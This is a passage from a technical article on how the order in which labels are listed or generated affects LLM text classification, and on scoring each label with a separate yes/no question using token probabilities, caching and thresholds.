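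The two findings may be compatible. The standard deviation measures only a consistent preference for certain options, whereas Wei and colleagues counted every changed answer, including changes that cancel out. If reversing the list moves some borderline answers towards the first option and as many away from it, a large share of answers can change without any overall preference. GPT-3.5 could have had a steady preference for certain letters and also reacted to order in a less regular way.

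Removing the option letters does not always remove order effects. In Zheng and colleagues' study, some models had almost no bias left without the letters, but others were still clearly biased. In two Llama 2 models, the bias grew slightly on two of the three test sets, which suggests that the effect of the letters had been partly cancelling an effect of position.

It is less clear why models prefer particular letters. He, Zheng and Han (2026), in *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, point to training data. Lists in ordinary text usually start with "A" or "1", and the right answers in a training set may fall under one letter more often than the others. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Zheng and colleagues found no consistent preference among Llama models of different sizes that had learned from the same data. Examples in the prompt can also change the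 preference. The 30B Llama model avoided C when the prompt had no worked examples and leaned towards C when it had five.

### Why most texts keep their label

Label order can affect a model's scores for every text but change only a few of the labels it assigns. Suppose a model scores each label by how well it fits the text, then adds 0.5 to the score of whichever label comes first. The table shows the results for a borderline paper and a clear one. The scores are invented, and the percentages are the probabilities calculated from them.

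| | Interesting hypothesis | Technical advance | New finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Borderline paper:** content score | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Probability, original list | **51%** | 11% | 38% |
| Probability, reversed list | 30% | 11% | **60%** |
| **Clear paper:** content score | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Probability, original list | 18% | 4% | **79%** |
| Probability, reversed list | 7% | 3% | **90%** |

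The push is the same size for both papers, but only the borderline paper's label changes. Reversing the list changes the answer only if the content scores of the two leading labels differ by less than the push. Here the gap must be below 0.5, which means that without the push, the model would split its probability between the two labels no more unevenly than 62% to 38%. The flip rate therefore depends on both the strength of the push and how many texts are that close.

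Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed much the same explanation in 2023, and two of their checks support it. When they kept only the model's two or three most likely options, accuracy hardly changed in most cases, which suggests that those options had been competing mainly with each other. They also asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, and the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions whose answers depended on order. That figure would be more persuasive if it were compared with the figure for questions whose answers did not depend on order.

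A model that is nearly always right has few close cases, so its order bias may be too small to detect. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites Tamba's study of four commercial models, where position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between about 60% and 95%.

In practice, the effect of order is unlikely to be the same size for every text. Each label's vectors depend on which other labels come before it, as the first table showed, so the effect can vary with the labels as well as the abstract. The example explains why the answer changes mostly in close cases, but a few confident answers will change too.

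### An order effect without causal attention

If causal attention were the only cause, a model without it should give the same answer whatever the order of the options. *Maya a1*, by Khan and Logesh, tests such a model, a small classifier called Laya. Laya is an encoder, so its tokens can draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. It puts a marker token in front of each option, processes the whole input at once and turns the vector at each marker into a score, without generating any text.

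Laya nevertheless changed its answer to 25.8% of 951 questions under at least one reordering of the options. About a third of the questions were in languages other than English, many of which this English model could barely handle, but the rate was still 19.7% on the English questions. Causal attention can't be responsible. The last two layers, which compare the options with each other, contain no position information, so Khan and Logesh conclude that order enters through the encoder's rotary position embeddings.

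Training probably taught the model to use that information. Laya's training program presents the options in the order the question lists them unless the user turns on shuffling, and its documentation warns that the model can learn a preference for certain positions as a result. To test this, Khan and Logesh trained Laya further on 2,818 examples in three ways:

| Version of Laya | Flip rate | Average accuracy |
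|---|---|---|
| As released | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Further training, options in their usual order | 11.4% | 86.6% |
| Further training, options shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% |
| Further training, options shuffled, parallel layout | 0.5% | 86.0% |

Most of the improvement came from training on the task itself. Even without shuffling, training cut the flip rate by more than half and raised accuracy by over 17 points. This fits the explanation that order affects the label in close cases, since a model that is better at the task should have fewer of them. In the released model, the flip rate was 54% for the third of questions with the lowest confidence, 16% for the middle third and 8% for the third with the highest confidence.

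The benefit of shuffling is less certain than it appears in the table. Khan and Logesh repeated the training with different random seeds. Flip rates ranged from 7.2% to 9.6% in the four shuffled runs and from 8.6% to 13.8% in the three unshuffled runs. The average was lower with shuffling, as expected (8.5% compared with 11.3%), but the ranges overlap and there are few runs.

The parallel layout, which Laya's developers had written but not used in any published version, made a much larger difference. It gives every option the same starting position and stops the options from affecting each other in the encoder, though the last two layers can still compare them. With this layout, only about five of the 951 answers changed when the order changed, and rounding errors may explain those.

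Khan and Logesh also gave each version 12 options with identical descriptions and randomly assigned letters, so that only position and letter could influence the choice. A model with no position preference would assign each position 8.3% of the probability. The released model assigned 18% to the most probable position and 4% to the least probable, a ratio of 4.9. The ratio was 2.2 after training with shuffling, 1.4 after training without it and 1.2 with the parallel layout.

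The shuffled model had a stronger preference for certain positions than the unshuffled one, even though it changed fewer answers on real questions. The content of the options usually outweighed this preference. The parallel layout did not remove the preference for letters. Evening out the letters would have required moving about 6% of the probability, compared with 2% for the positions. This is further evidence that the two effects have separate causes.

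Laya shows that an order effect can occur without causal attention. It doesn't show how much causal attention contributes in the far larger models that people usually prompt. The parallel layout both gives the options shared positions and separates them from each other, so the experiment doesn't establish which change mattered more.

### Removing order from models that write text

In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) changed causal attention and position information one at a time in Gemma 2B, a small Google model that normally has both. They trained each version on school science questions, most with four options, and tested it with the options in every order. The second column of results counts a question as right only if the model answered it correctly in every order.

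| Version of Gemma 2B | Average accuracy | Right in every order |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| No position information | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| No causal attention within the prompt | 57.6% | 27.5% |
| Set-LLM | 57.8% | 57.8% |

Removing causal attention alone barely helped. Removing position information alone didn't help either, and it made the model much worse overall because word order matters within the text. Causal attention and position information can each convey the order of the options without the other, so it is misleading to call either one *the* cause. Egressy and Stühmer cite a proof that a model with causal attention can reconstruct the order of its input without any position information.

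Like Laya's parallel layout, Set-LLM starts every option at the same position and prevents options from drawing on each other, but it keeps the word order within each option. The options can't be labeled with letters or numbers, because the labels would put them back in order. The method worked on larger models too. On three-option questions about social situations, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 80.8% accuracy and answered 73.9% of the questions correctly in every order. The Set-LLM version scored 81.5% on both measures.

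The main drawback is that the model needs further training to work with the new layout. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) made similar changes without training, using a method called set-based prompting. On a set of common-sense questions, the accuracy of every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed within the range that the unmodified model showed across two orders. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025) later found that training a model on such prompts improved its accuracy and its robustness to reordering.

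McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tested each change separately. Preventing the options from attending to each other reduced the difference between the normal and reversed orders much more than giving them the same positions did, though the size of the effect varied by model. This supports the idea that unequal access to the other labels is an important part of the problem. It doesn't contradict the Gemma result, because Egressy and Stühmer removed causal attention so that every option could attend to all the others, while McIlroy-Young and colleagues kept the options separate.

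However, if the options are separated, a model may represent "technical advance" less precisely because it can't draw on "new finding" while doing so. PINE, a method by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, still lets each option attend to all the others. It assigns positions according to how strongly the options attend to each other, not their order in the prompt.

The researchers tested PINE on a task where Llama 3 70B had to choose the better of two answers to reasoning problems. The unmodified model was right 87.8% of the time when the better answer came first and 80.3% when it came second. With PINE, it was right 87.6% of the time in either order. The researchers report a gain of 8.7 points over a random-order score of 78.9%, but that score is lower than both fixed-order scores, and a random mixture of the two orders should fall between them. Over the average of the two fixed orders, the gain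 is between 3 and 4 points.

All of these methods need access to the model's internals, so people who use a commercial model through its provider can't apply them. Asking about each label separately achieves something similar with the prompt alone, but the model then never compares the labels, whereas Set-LLM and PINE still let the final token draw on all of them.

### When the model writes several labels

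The order of the list is not the only source of trouble in a multi-label task. Each label the model writes also affects the probability of the next. For a text *x* and two labels, *y*₁ and then *y*₂, the chain rule of probability gives

*P*(*y*₁, *y*₂ | *x*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁)

The judgements in a written list are therefore not separate, even if the prompt asks the model to consider each label on its own.

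Suppose a model starts its answer for a paper with "new finding" 70% of the time and with "technical advance" 30% of the time. When it starts with "new finding", it adds "technical advance" 20% of the time and otherwise stops. When it starts with "technical advance", it adds "new finding" 60% of the time. Under greedy decoding, the paper gets only "new finding". If the prompt led the model to start with "technical advance", greedy decoding would give the paper both labels.

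A consistent set of beliefs about the paper would give a pair of labels the same probability in either order. For two labels *A* and *B* that either apply or don't, *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* | *A*) must equal *P*(*B*) × *P*(*A* | *B*), because each is the probability that both labels apply. But a language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, and nothing requires two different sequences to have the same probability. In this example, "new finding, technical advance" has a probability of 0.14, and "technical advance, new finding" has a probability of 0.18.

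Some dependence between labels is reasonable. Papers that introduce a method often report a finding made with it, so knowing that one label applies can be evidence about the other. But a label the model has just written adds no new evidence, because the model derived it from the same abstract. If that label is wrong, it may make the next label wrong too.

### What happens at each step

Ma and colleagues examined the probabilities that Llama 3 models assigned to each label while writing their answers. They used models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, before and after training to follow instructions, and also after further training on the task. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. The four tasks included SemEval, which asks which of 11 emotions a tweet expresses, and GoEmotions, which uses seven groups of emotions.

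The larger and further-trained models typically gave a single label a probability close to 100% at each step. The smallest untuned model's top probability was only around 40% on SemEval, so writing labels in sequence does not always lead to near-certainty.

The second most probable label at one step did not come next in 48.1% to 69.2% of cases on SemEval, depending on the model, and in 22.2% to 49.8% on GoEmotions. It would always have come next if the models had worked down their initial rankings. When it did not come next, it usually never appeared. The label that did come next often had a probability close to zero one step earlier.

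First-step probabilities may therefore be a poor measure of confidence, since a label with almost no probability at that step can still end up in the answer, while the second most likely label may not. The probabilities also did little to predict when a model would stop, as they looked much the same for the last label as for earlier ones. The number of labels depended heavily on the worked examples, and models gave several labels more often when more of the examples had several.

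Ma and colleagues' analysis shows that what a model has already written changes the probabilities for what comes next. It is weaker evidence that a different generation order would produce a different set of labels. A model that had learned to write labels in the order the prompt lists them would skip its runner-up whenever another applicable label came earlier on the list, yet it might produce the same set in any order. Testing this requires changing the generation order and comparing the results.

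### Changing the generation order

The ideal experiment would change only the order in which the model must write its answers, keeping the prompt's list of labels and the model the same. The available experiments all differ from this in some way.

The closest evidence is from *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025), which trained models to decide on a fixed set of labels in different orders. On a collection of toxic comments with four labels, Qwen2.5-3B was 76.2% accurate in the standard order, 71.0% in the reverse order and 78.9% in the best order. Other models were less sensitive to order, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did slightly better in the reverse order. Across all the models and English datasets, average accuracy was 82.3% for the standard order, 81.4% for the reverse and 84.3% for the best. Part of the best order's advantage is probably luck, because four labels have 24 possible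 orders and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

Older systems trained to write labels in sequence also depended on the order of the labels in their training data. *A Deep Reinforced Sequence-to-Set Model for Multi-Label Text Classification* (2018) found that shuffling those labels hurt an ordinary sequence model, and reduced the problem by rewarding the model for producing the right set of labels in any order. In *Cluster-Guided Label Generation in Extreme Multi-Label Classification* (2023), putting rare labels first improved results for rare labels but lowered overall performance, while putting common labels first did the opposite. This trade-off would be relevant to a rare category such as "interesting hypothesis", but both studies trained purpose-built models, and a prompted LLM may behave differently.

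The order in which a model generates its answer matters when one part is supposed to build on another. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that ordinary language models became significantly less accurate when the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning. Diffusion language models, which can fill in the parts of a text in any order, kept their accuracy. Labels are different, because a model can decide whether "technical advance" applies without first deciding whether "new finding" does.

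*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had three OpenAI models score a description of a new business on ten criteria, either in ten separate prompts or in one answer with ten fields. Most scores shifted by a small to moderate amount between the two formats, with one large shift for GPT-4o. The experiment used a single description and did not vary the order of the fields, so it can't separate the effect of earlier answers from that of having all ten criteria in the prompt.

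A team can run the missing test on its own texts by comparing two versions of a prompt. Both define the labels in the same order and ask for a line with "yes" or "no" for each. One version asks for the lines in that order, and the other asks for them in reverse. Since the definitions stay in the same order, any difference in the answers beyond the noise floor must come from the order in which the model was asked to write them.

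*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes another test, which measures the dependence directly. The researcher creates two branches of the conversation, inserts a different answer to the first question in each, and then asks the second question. The procedure is repeated with the questions swapped. For our labels, the researcher would state in one branch that the paper is a technical advance and in the other that it is not, then compare the probability of "yes" for "new finding" in the two. A large difference would show that the second judgement depends heavily on the first, although some of that dependence may reflect a real association between the labels.

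## Asking about each label separately

Asking about each label separately avoids the effects of both the order in which the prompt lists the labels and the order in which the model generates them. It requires changing only the prompt, and it works best when the model's provider reports token probabilities.

### The procedure

1. Write a definition for each label that makes sense on its own. A definition such as "any contribution other than a technical advance" would bring a second label back into the prompt.
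2. Write one template for all the labels, with the instructions first, the text second and the question about the label last. Ending with the label makes the method much cheaper, for reasons explained below.
3. Send each question as a new request, with no earlier questions or answers in the conversation.
4. Limit the answer to one token and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens.
5. Add up the probabilities of all spellings of "Yes" and of all spellings of "No", then compute *p* with the formula below.

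For the Oregon paper, one of the three prompts could look like this (the definition is only an illustration):

> Read the abstract and answer the question after it with one word, Yes or No.
>
> Abstract: [abstract]
>
> Question: Does this paper present a technical advance, meaning a new or improved method, tool or material?

The other two prompts are identical up to the words "Does this paper present". The score for each label is

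*p* = *P*(Yes) / (*P*(Yes) + *P*(No))

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.52, "yes" 0.05 and "Yes" with a space in front 0.03, for a total of 0.60. The spellings of "No" add up to 0.30, and the other 0.10 goes to tokens such as "The" or "Based". Then *p* is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30), or 0.67. Log-probabilities need to be exponentiated before they are added. If "Yes" and "No" together get only a small share, the model would usually have started its answer some other way, and the prompt needs fixing before *p* means much.

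If each word had only one spelling, the formula would simplify. Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, leaving

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*z*(No) − *z*(Yes)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between two token scores, the same function that turns the output of a logistic regression into a probability.

Many interfaces report only the most likely tokens, so one of the two answers may be missing. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies texts by the moral values they express, looks for both answers among the top 20 tokens and, if only one is there, sets its probability to 1. The error is usually tiny, because a missing token can't be more probable than the twentieth. If "Yes" has 0.95 and the twentieth token has 0.0001, the true *p* is at least about 0.9999. But texts with a score of exactly 1 can't be ranked against each other.

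It is also worth checking that each answer is a single token in the model's vocabulary. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026), this check runs for "yes" and "no" whenever a model is loaded. Other pairs of words work too. For example, *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) uses the probability of "True".

### Where the method comes from

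Long before prompted language models, people handled multi-label tasks by training a separate yes/no classifier for each label. This approach is called one-against-the-rest because each classifier learns to tell examples of its label from examples of everything else. A prompted model has no examples of the other labels to learn from, and its cutoff between yes and no isn't fitted to the data, so the user has to define each label clearly and choose a threshold.

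In *SIGHT*, Wang, Wirawarn and colleagues (2023) arrived at separate questions by trial and error. They wanted GPT-3.5 to sort 15,784 YouTube comments on MIT mathematics lectures into nine categories of feedback, such as confusion, gratitude and remarks on teaching methods. Their first prompt defined all nine categories and asked for the best one. Agreement with human annotators was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They then split the choice into stages, grouping categories that the model often confused, but agreement reached only about 0.6. Finally, they asked about each category in its own prompt.

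The researchers asked about each category separately for reasons other than order bias. Many comments fitted several categories, and the model did not reliably follow the rules for choosing one. It also reacted to the names of the categories. The researchers had restricted "gratitude" to comments containing "thanks" or "thank", but the model applied it to anything that sounded appreciative. Agreement improved when they renamed the category "thanks". A separate question can avoid this problem by leaving out the name. Theirs gave a description and asked whether it was true of the comment.

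In 2025, Li proposed asking about each label separately to remedy the order effects of causal attention. The other labels don't influence the resulting probabilities, but the wording of the question still does, so Li's description of these probabilities as the model's "genuine preference distribution" is too strong.

Later that year, Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) introduced the same format under the name "dichotomic prompting" in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*. They labelled Polish texts on 24 dimensions, including emotions and qualities such as "trustworthy" and "political". They wanted to add labels without retraining a model, and to avoid the errors that small models make when filling in a structured form with 24 fields. One of their four models could not reliably produce such a form. Like the SIGHT researchers, they used the model's answer rather than its probability. Ma and colleagues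 also tested a method that asks about one label at a time, which they call "unary breakdown".

### What the method guarantees

The proof that label order can't matter takes two lines:

- The prompt *q*(*x*, *l*) contains only the text *x* and the label *l*, so the score *p*(*x*, *l*) depends on nothing else that varies.
- Reordering the label set changes only when each prompt is sent, so every label keeps the same score.

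The same argument applies to changes to the label set. A researcher who adds a fourth contribution type halfway through a project only has to ask one new question per paper, and the existing scores stay valid. With a joint prompt, the extra label could change any of the earlier answers.

The proof assumes that the model returns the same probabilities whenever it gets the same prompt. In real systems these probabilities vary slightly, so a test that sends the questions in two different orders may still find small differences. They come from this variation or from a programming error, such as leaving earlier questions in the conversation when asking the next one.

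Even when we ask about each label separately, order can affect the result through the program that picks the final label. For the Oregon paper, Li's scores from Llama 3.1 8B, scaled to add to one, were 0.326 for "interesting hypothesis" and 0.337 for both "technical advance" and "new finding". Many programs break a tie by taking the first maximum. If the unrounded scores were also equal, such a program would choose whichever of the two labels came first in its list.

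When a model is asked about each label separately, a flip rate of zero under reordering is not evidence that the labels are right. A model that gave every label of every text a score of 0.5 would also have a flip rate of zero. A study that reports this result as an advantage of the method has only confirmed that the program works as intended.

Other features of the prompt can still affect the scores:

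- The order of "Yes" and "No" in the instructions. A team can test this by writing "No or Yes" for a sample of texts. If the scores move, averaging the two versions reduces the effect but doubles the number of requests.
- The place of the label. Langner and colleagues tried three arrangements of the instructions, text and label and found no significant difference in F1, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed labels and false ones. This is reassuring, but an average score can hide changes in individual answers.
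- The wording of the definition. GPT-3.5 did not reliably count short comments such as "Marvelous!!!" as general feedback until the SIGHT researchers added the phrase "general sentiment/adjective" to their description.
- Worked examples. With three examples in the prompt, agreement in the SIGHT study rose from 0.35 to 0.52 for remarks on teaching methods and fell from 0.48 to 0.16 for clarifications. The fall is weak evidence, because the annotators had found only seven clarifications in their sample.

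Unlike label order, these features are the same for every label, so they can't favour one because of its place in a list. They can still affect some labels more than others, since a general tendency to answer "Yes" would mostly change the answers in close cases.

### "Is this the main contribution?" or "does this label apply?"

Li's question, "Is the main contribution of this paper 'Technical Advance'?", is much like the example prompt above, but the word "main" makes the task single-label. The order of the labels still can't affect the answer. However, the prompt doesn't name the alternatives, so the model has to compare the label with whatever other contributions it can infer from the abstract, and these may not be the ones the researcher has in mind. The main contribution of the Oregon paper could reasonably be "policy analysis", which is not one of Li's three labels, and then the correct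 answer to all three questions would be "No". The published scores don't show whether this happened, because after scaling, three confident "No" answers and three confident "Yes" answers both give each label a score of about a third.

At most one contribution can be the main one, so a consistent model's three raw scores (*p*) should add to no more than 1. If they are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the model is probably ignoring the word "main" and answering whether each label applies. With the "apply" wording, a total of 2.1 would be reasonable.

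For multi-label tasks, "does this label apply?" is the natural question. The choice is less obvious for single-label tasks. Asking whether a label is the main one matches the task, but the answer depends on other labels that the model isn't shown. Asking whether the label applies is clearer, but several labels may get high scores. Testing both wordings on a few hundred texts with expert labels is probably the only way to find out which works better for a given task.

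The verb in the question matters for similar reasons. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* asks whether a document *expresses* a label, whereas Langner and colleagues ask in their original instructions which emotions a text *evokes*. A plain news report about a flood may evoke sadness without expressing any. The question should use the same verb as the human annotators' instructions, so that the model and the annotators answer the same question.

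Labels such as "other" and "none of the above" don't work as separate questions, since they have no meaning without the rest of the list. Annotators in the SIGHT study used "N/A" for jokes, trolling, comments with no clear link to the video and anything that didn't fit another category, but the question for the model covered only jokes and trolling. It is usually better to assign a leftover category when no other label scores high enough than to ask about it separately.

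### When a model gives no log-probabilities

One substitute is to ask the same question many times and use the share of "Yes" answers. The temperature has to be 1. At 0 the answers would nearly all be the same, and at 0.5 a true *p* of 0.70 would appear as 0.84. With *n* answers, the standard error of the estimate is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a *p* near 0.5, ten answers give a 95% margin of error of about 0.31 either way. A hundred answers reduce it to 0.10, and reaching 0.05 takes about 385. Rare labels are especially hard to measure this way. If the true *p* is 0.02, ten answers contain no "Yes" 82% of the time, so most such texts look the same as texts with a *p* of zero. Sampling can find the texts on which a model's answers vary, but ranking texts or setting a precise threshold takes many answers per text.

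The other substitute is to ask the model to write down a probability. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) lists this and first-token probabilities as ways to get scores that allow an adjustable threshold. Asking for a written probability takes only one request per label, but models often write round numbers such as 0.8 or 0.95, so many texts get the same score. There is also no formula for the margin of error. Repeating the question shows how much the number varies, but not whether it is too high on average.

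*System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites one earlier study in which stated probabilities matched the actual frequency of right answers better than token probabilities did, and another in which stated probabilities were overconfident. Whichever substitute a team uses, each request should contain only one label. A prompt that asks for 24 probabilities at once is a joint prompt, so the guarantee no longer applies.

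Reasoning models need more care even when their token probabilities are available. The model writes some reasoning *r* before it answers, and the overall probability of "Yes" is an average over everything it might have written:

*P*(Yes | *x*, *l*) = Σᵣ *P*(*r* | *x*, *l*) × *P*(Yes | *x*, *l*, *r*)

Suppose that in 70% of runs the model's reasoning favours the label and the model then answers "Yes" with probability 0.99, while in the other runs it answers "Yes" with probability 0.01. The overall probability of "Yes", *p*, is about 0.70, but any single run will show 0.99 or 0.01. The token probability after the reasoning mostly measures whether the answer follows from that reasoning. To measure the model's uncertainty about the text, the user has to repeat the whole process, including the reasoning, or turn reasoning off.

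### What current interfaces return

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read every token probability. Access through commercial interfaces is less dependable, and some no longer offer it.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Google's Gemini models in July 2025. By August 2026, a reply to J_Kvt in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* had confirmed that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intentional. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users complain that their programs stopped working overnight, including one who was running a classifier. A project that depends on log-probabilities should therefore collect them in one go and save the raw values, or use a model it can download and keep.

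OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 return log-probabilities when reasoning is off. Some of these models returned the probability of the chosen token but gave an error when asked for two or more alternatives. A later test got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but none from its smaller version. OpenAI allows users to turn off reasoning in GPT-5.6, but that doesn't guarantee log-probabilities, so it is worth sending a test request first.

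The probability of the chosen token is often enough to estimate *p*. If the model answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.95, "No" can have at most 0.05, so *p* lies between 0.95 and 1. The range is wider when the model is less certain. A "Yes" at 0.60 means only that *p* is at least 0.60, though *p* will be close to 0.60 if the model rarely answers with anything but "Yes" or "No".

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities without giving an error, so a program may run normally and never receive them. It also returns only one answer per request, so 20 samples take 20 requests. Thinking, Anthropic's name for reasoning, is on by default in Claude 5 models.

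Reasoning can't be turned off in some models. Chen and colleagues, who tested 30 models on a large set of decisions, list five: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and two sizes of gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model. They read gpt-oss's probabilities after its reasoning and asked all the closed language models to state probabilities.

The OpenAI Decisions API, a newer kind of service that runs on GPT-6 Luna, takes a text and a yes/no question and returns a probability for each answer without writing anything. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it took a median of 140 milliseconds per request and cost about 11 cents per 1,000 requests. It was right 68.6% of the time on their non-agent tasks, compared with 71.2% for GPT-6 Luna with stated probabilities, but its probabilities were better calibrated (closer to how often the answers were right). The service accepts several questions about the same text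 in one request, but sending label questions one at a time is safer unless a test shows that the other questions don't affect the answer.

### Cost and prefix caching

Separate questions look wasteful because each one repeats the whole text. Suppose the instructions and text take up 500 tokens, and each of 24 labels adds an ending of 20 tokens. The model then has to process

24 × (500 + 20) = 12,480 tokens

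for every text. A joint prompt with the same 24 endings in one list would need only 500 + 24 × 20 = 980.

Prefix caching removes nearly all of this difference. Causal attention, which makes label order matter in a joint prompt, also means that two prompts starting with the same 500 tokens have identical vectors for those tokens. A server with prefix caching stores and reuses the results of the first computation, so it only has to process the ending of each further question. The total for 24 labels is again 500 + 24 × 20 = 980 tokens.

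The saving depends on where the label is, because everything after the first difference between two prompts has to be processed again. If the 500 shared tokens consist of 100 for the instructions and 400 for the text, the totals are:

| Order of the prompt | Calculation | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, label, text | 100 + 24 × (20 + 400) | 10,180 |
| Text, label, instructions | 400 + 24 × (20 + 100) | 3,280 |
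| Instructions, text, label | 500 + 24 × 20 | 980 |

Langner and colleagues' timings show the same pattern. They ran Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model, on a single graphics processor and asked it about 1,000 texts of 300 tokens each. Moving the label from before the text to after it saved the most time, and moving it to the very end saved a little more. This held for every batch size (the number of texts processed at once) they tried.

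They also found that separate questions were faster on short texts than a joint prompt asking for all 24 answers in one structured form, despite the larger number of requests. A likely reason is that a form with 24 named fields takes well over a hundred tokens, written one after another, whereas the answer to each separate question takes only one token and the server can process many questions together.

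The advantage shrank as texts grew longer, up to 8,000 tokens, and as batches grew larger. Langner and colleagues suspect that the cache ran out of room and the server had to process some texts again. This could add a lot of time, since processing an 8,000-token text 24 times means processing 192,000 tokens. But the advantage would shrink even with a perfect cache, because both formats have to process the text once, which takes most of the time when the text is long. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The results also come from one small model on one machine, so a team with long documents or a larger model would need its own timing test.

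With a commercial provider, the saving also depends on the price of cached tokens, which is usually lower than the normal price but not zero. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 24 questions cost as much as about 2,130 ordinary tokens, roughly twice the joint prompt's input. Some providers cache only prompts above a minimum length, which a 500-token prefix may not reach. Caching may also depend on the interface. Anthropic, for example, supports it in its own software but not in the OpenAI-compatible version. Waiting for the first answer about a text before sending the other 23 questions generally helps, because the server can't reuse a computation it hasn't finished.

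Repeated sampling multiplies all of these figures. Sampling ten answers to each of 24 questions takes 240 requests per text, which use 124,800 input tokens without caching and 5,300 with it.

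## Turning separate probabilities into labels

Once the model has answered every question, each text has one score *p* per label. In a single-label task, the simplest rule is to pick the label with the highest score. Some people normalise the scores first, dividing each by their sum so that they add to one. For example, scores of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30 become 0.47, 0.35 and 0.18. The top label stays the same because normalising divides every score by the same number.

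In a multi-label task, each label has a threshold, and a text gets every label whose score exceeds it. A threshold of 0.5 is the obvious starting point, but the best one depends on which mistakes matter most. If a false label costs *c*₁ and a missed label costs *c*₂, assigning the label has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*₁, and leaving it off has an expected cost of *p**c*₂. Assigning it is cheaper when

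*p* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If missing a technical advance is four times as bad as wrongly reporting one, the threshold should be 0.2. This assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the texts with a score of 0.2 have the label. Raw scores are often not calibrated.

### What normalisation discards

Normalising the scores to sum to 1 removes the difference between a text that fits every label and one that fits none. A text that scores 0.9 on each of three labels ends up with one third for each, and so does a text that scores 0.01 on each. In a multi-label task, the first text should get all three labels and the second none, but with normalised scores and a threshold of 0.5, neither gets any.

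Li read the Oregon paper's normalised scores (0.326, 0.337 and 0.337) as equivalent to random guessing. Raw scores of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.93 would produce these figures, but so would 0.029, 0.030 and 0.030. Li's reliability score uses the normalised values, so it would be the same in both cases.

The raw scores are therefore worth saving. They sum to 2.76 in one of these cases and 0.089 in the other. A single-label project can also set a minimum for the highest score and send any text that falls below it to a person or a leftover category.

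### Scores that don't add to one

If exactly one label applies, a consistent model's raw scores should add to one. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested this on 100 pairs of sentences and 60 biomedical research questions, each with three mutually exclusive labels. Each prompt asked about one label but defined all three and stated that exactly one applied. This should have brought the totals closer to one than prompts that never mention the other labels would.

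The scores from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, added up to 0.71 on average. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the average sum was 1.14, and the sum exceeded one on 159 of the 160 items. Even after normalising, a label's separate score differed from its score in a joint prompt by an average of 0.085 for Qwen and 0.096 for Jev. Some of this difference could be order bias in the joint prompt, which was run in only one order per item. Whatever the cause, a threshold that works for one format may not work for the other.

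Probability theorists describe this kind of inconsistency using a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, someone who pays 1.14 in total for three bets, exactly one of which will pay out 1, is certain to lose 0.14. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used the largest guaranteed loss to measure inconsistency in forecasts about stock returns. They found more inconsistency when the events had richer logical relationships, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. Forecasting stock returns is very different from labelling, but a label set with subcategories has similar logical relationships.

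Some newer models do much better on simple checks. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) had seven models write down probabilities for related events in separate requests, and the probabilities of exclusive alternatives nearly always added to about one. Harder checks compared a model's direct answer with the answer implied by its other probabilities, where both depended on something the prompt didn't state, such as whether a source was careful. The two answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Four of the seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol to a small degree, had inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

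These results may be better than labelling would produce, because many of the problems could be solved by calculation. But within every model, the less consistent answers tended to be less accurate. Label probabilities that add up to far more or less than one may therefore be a useful sign that a person should check the text, although Potash tested a different kind of inconsistency.

### Leaning towards yes or no

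A model may favour "Yes" or "No" regardless of the question. If this bias adds the same amount to every label's log-odds (ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a label with probability *p*), the same label still scores highest, but the number of labels above a threshold can change. If the bias differs between labels, the highest-scoring label can change too.

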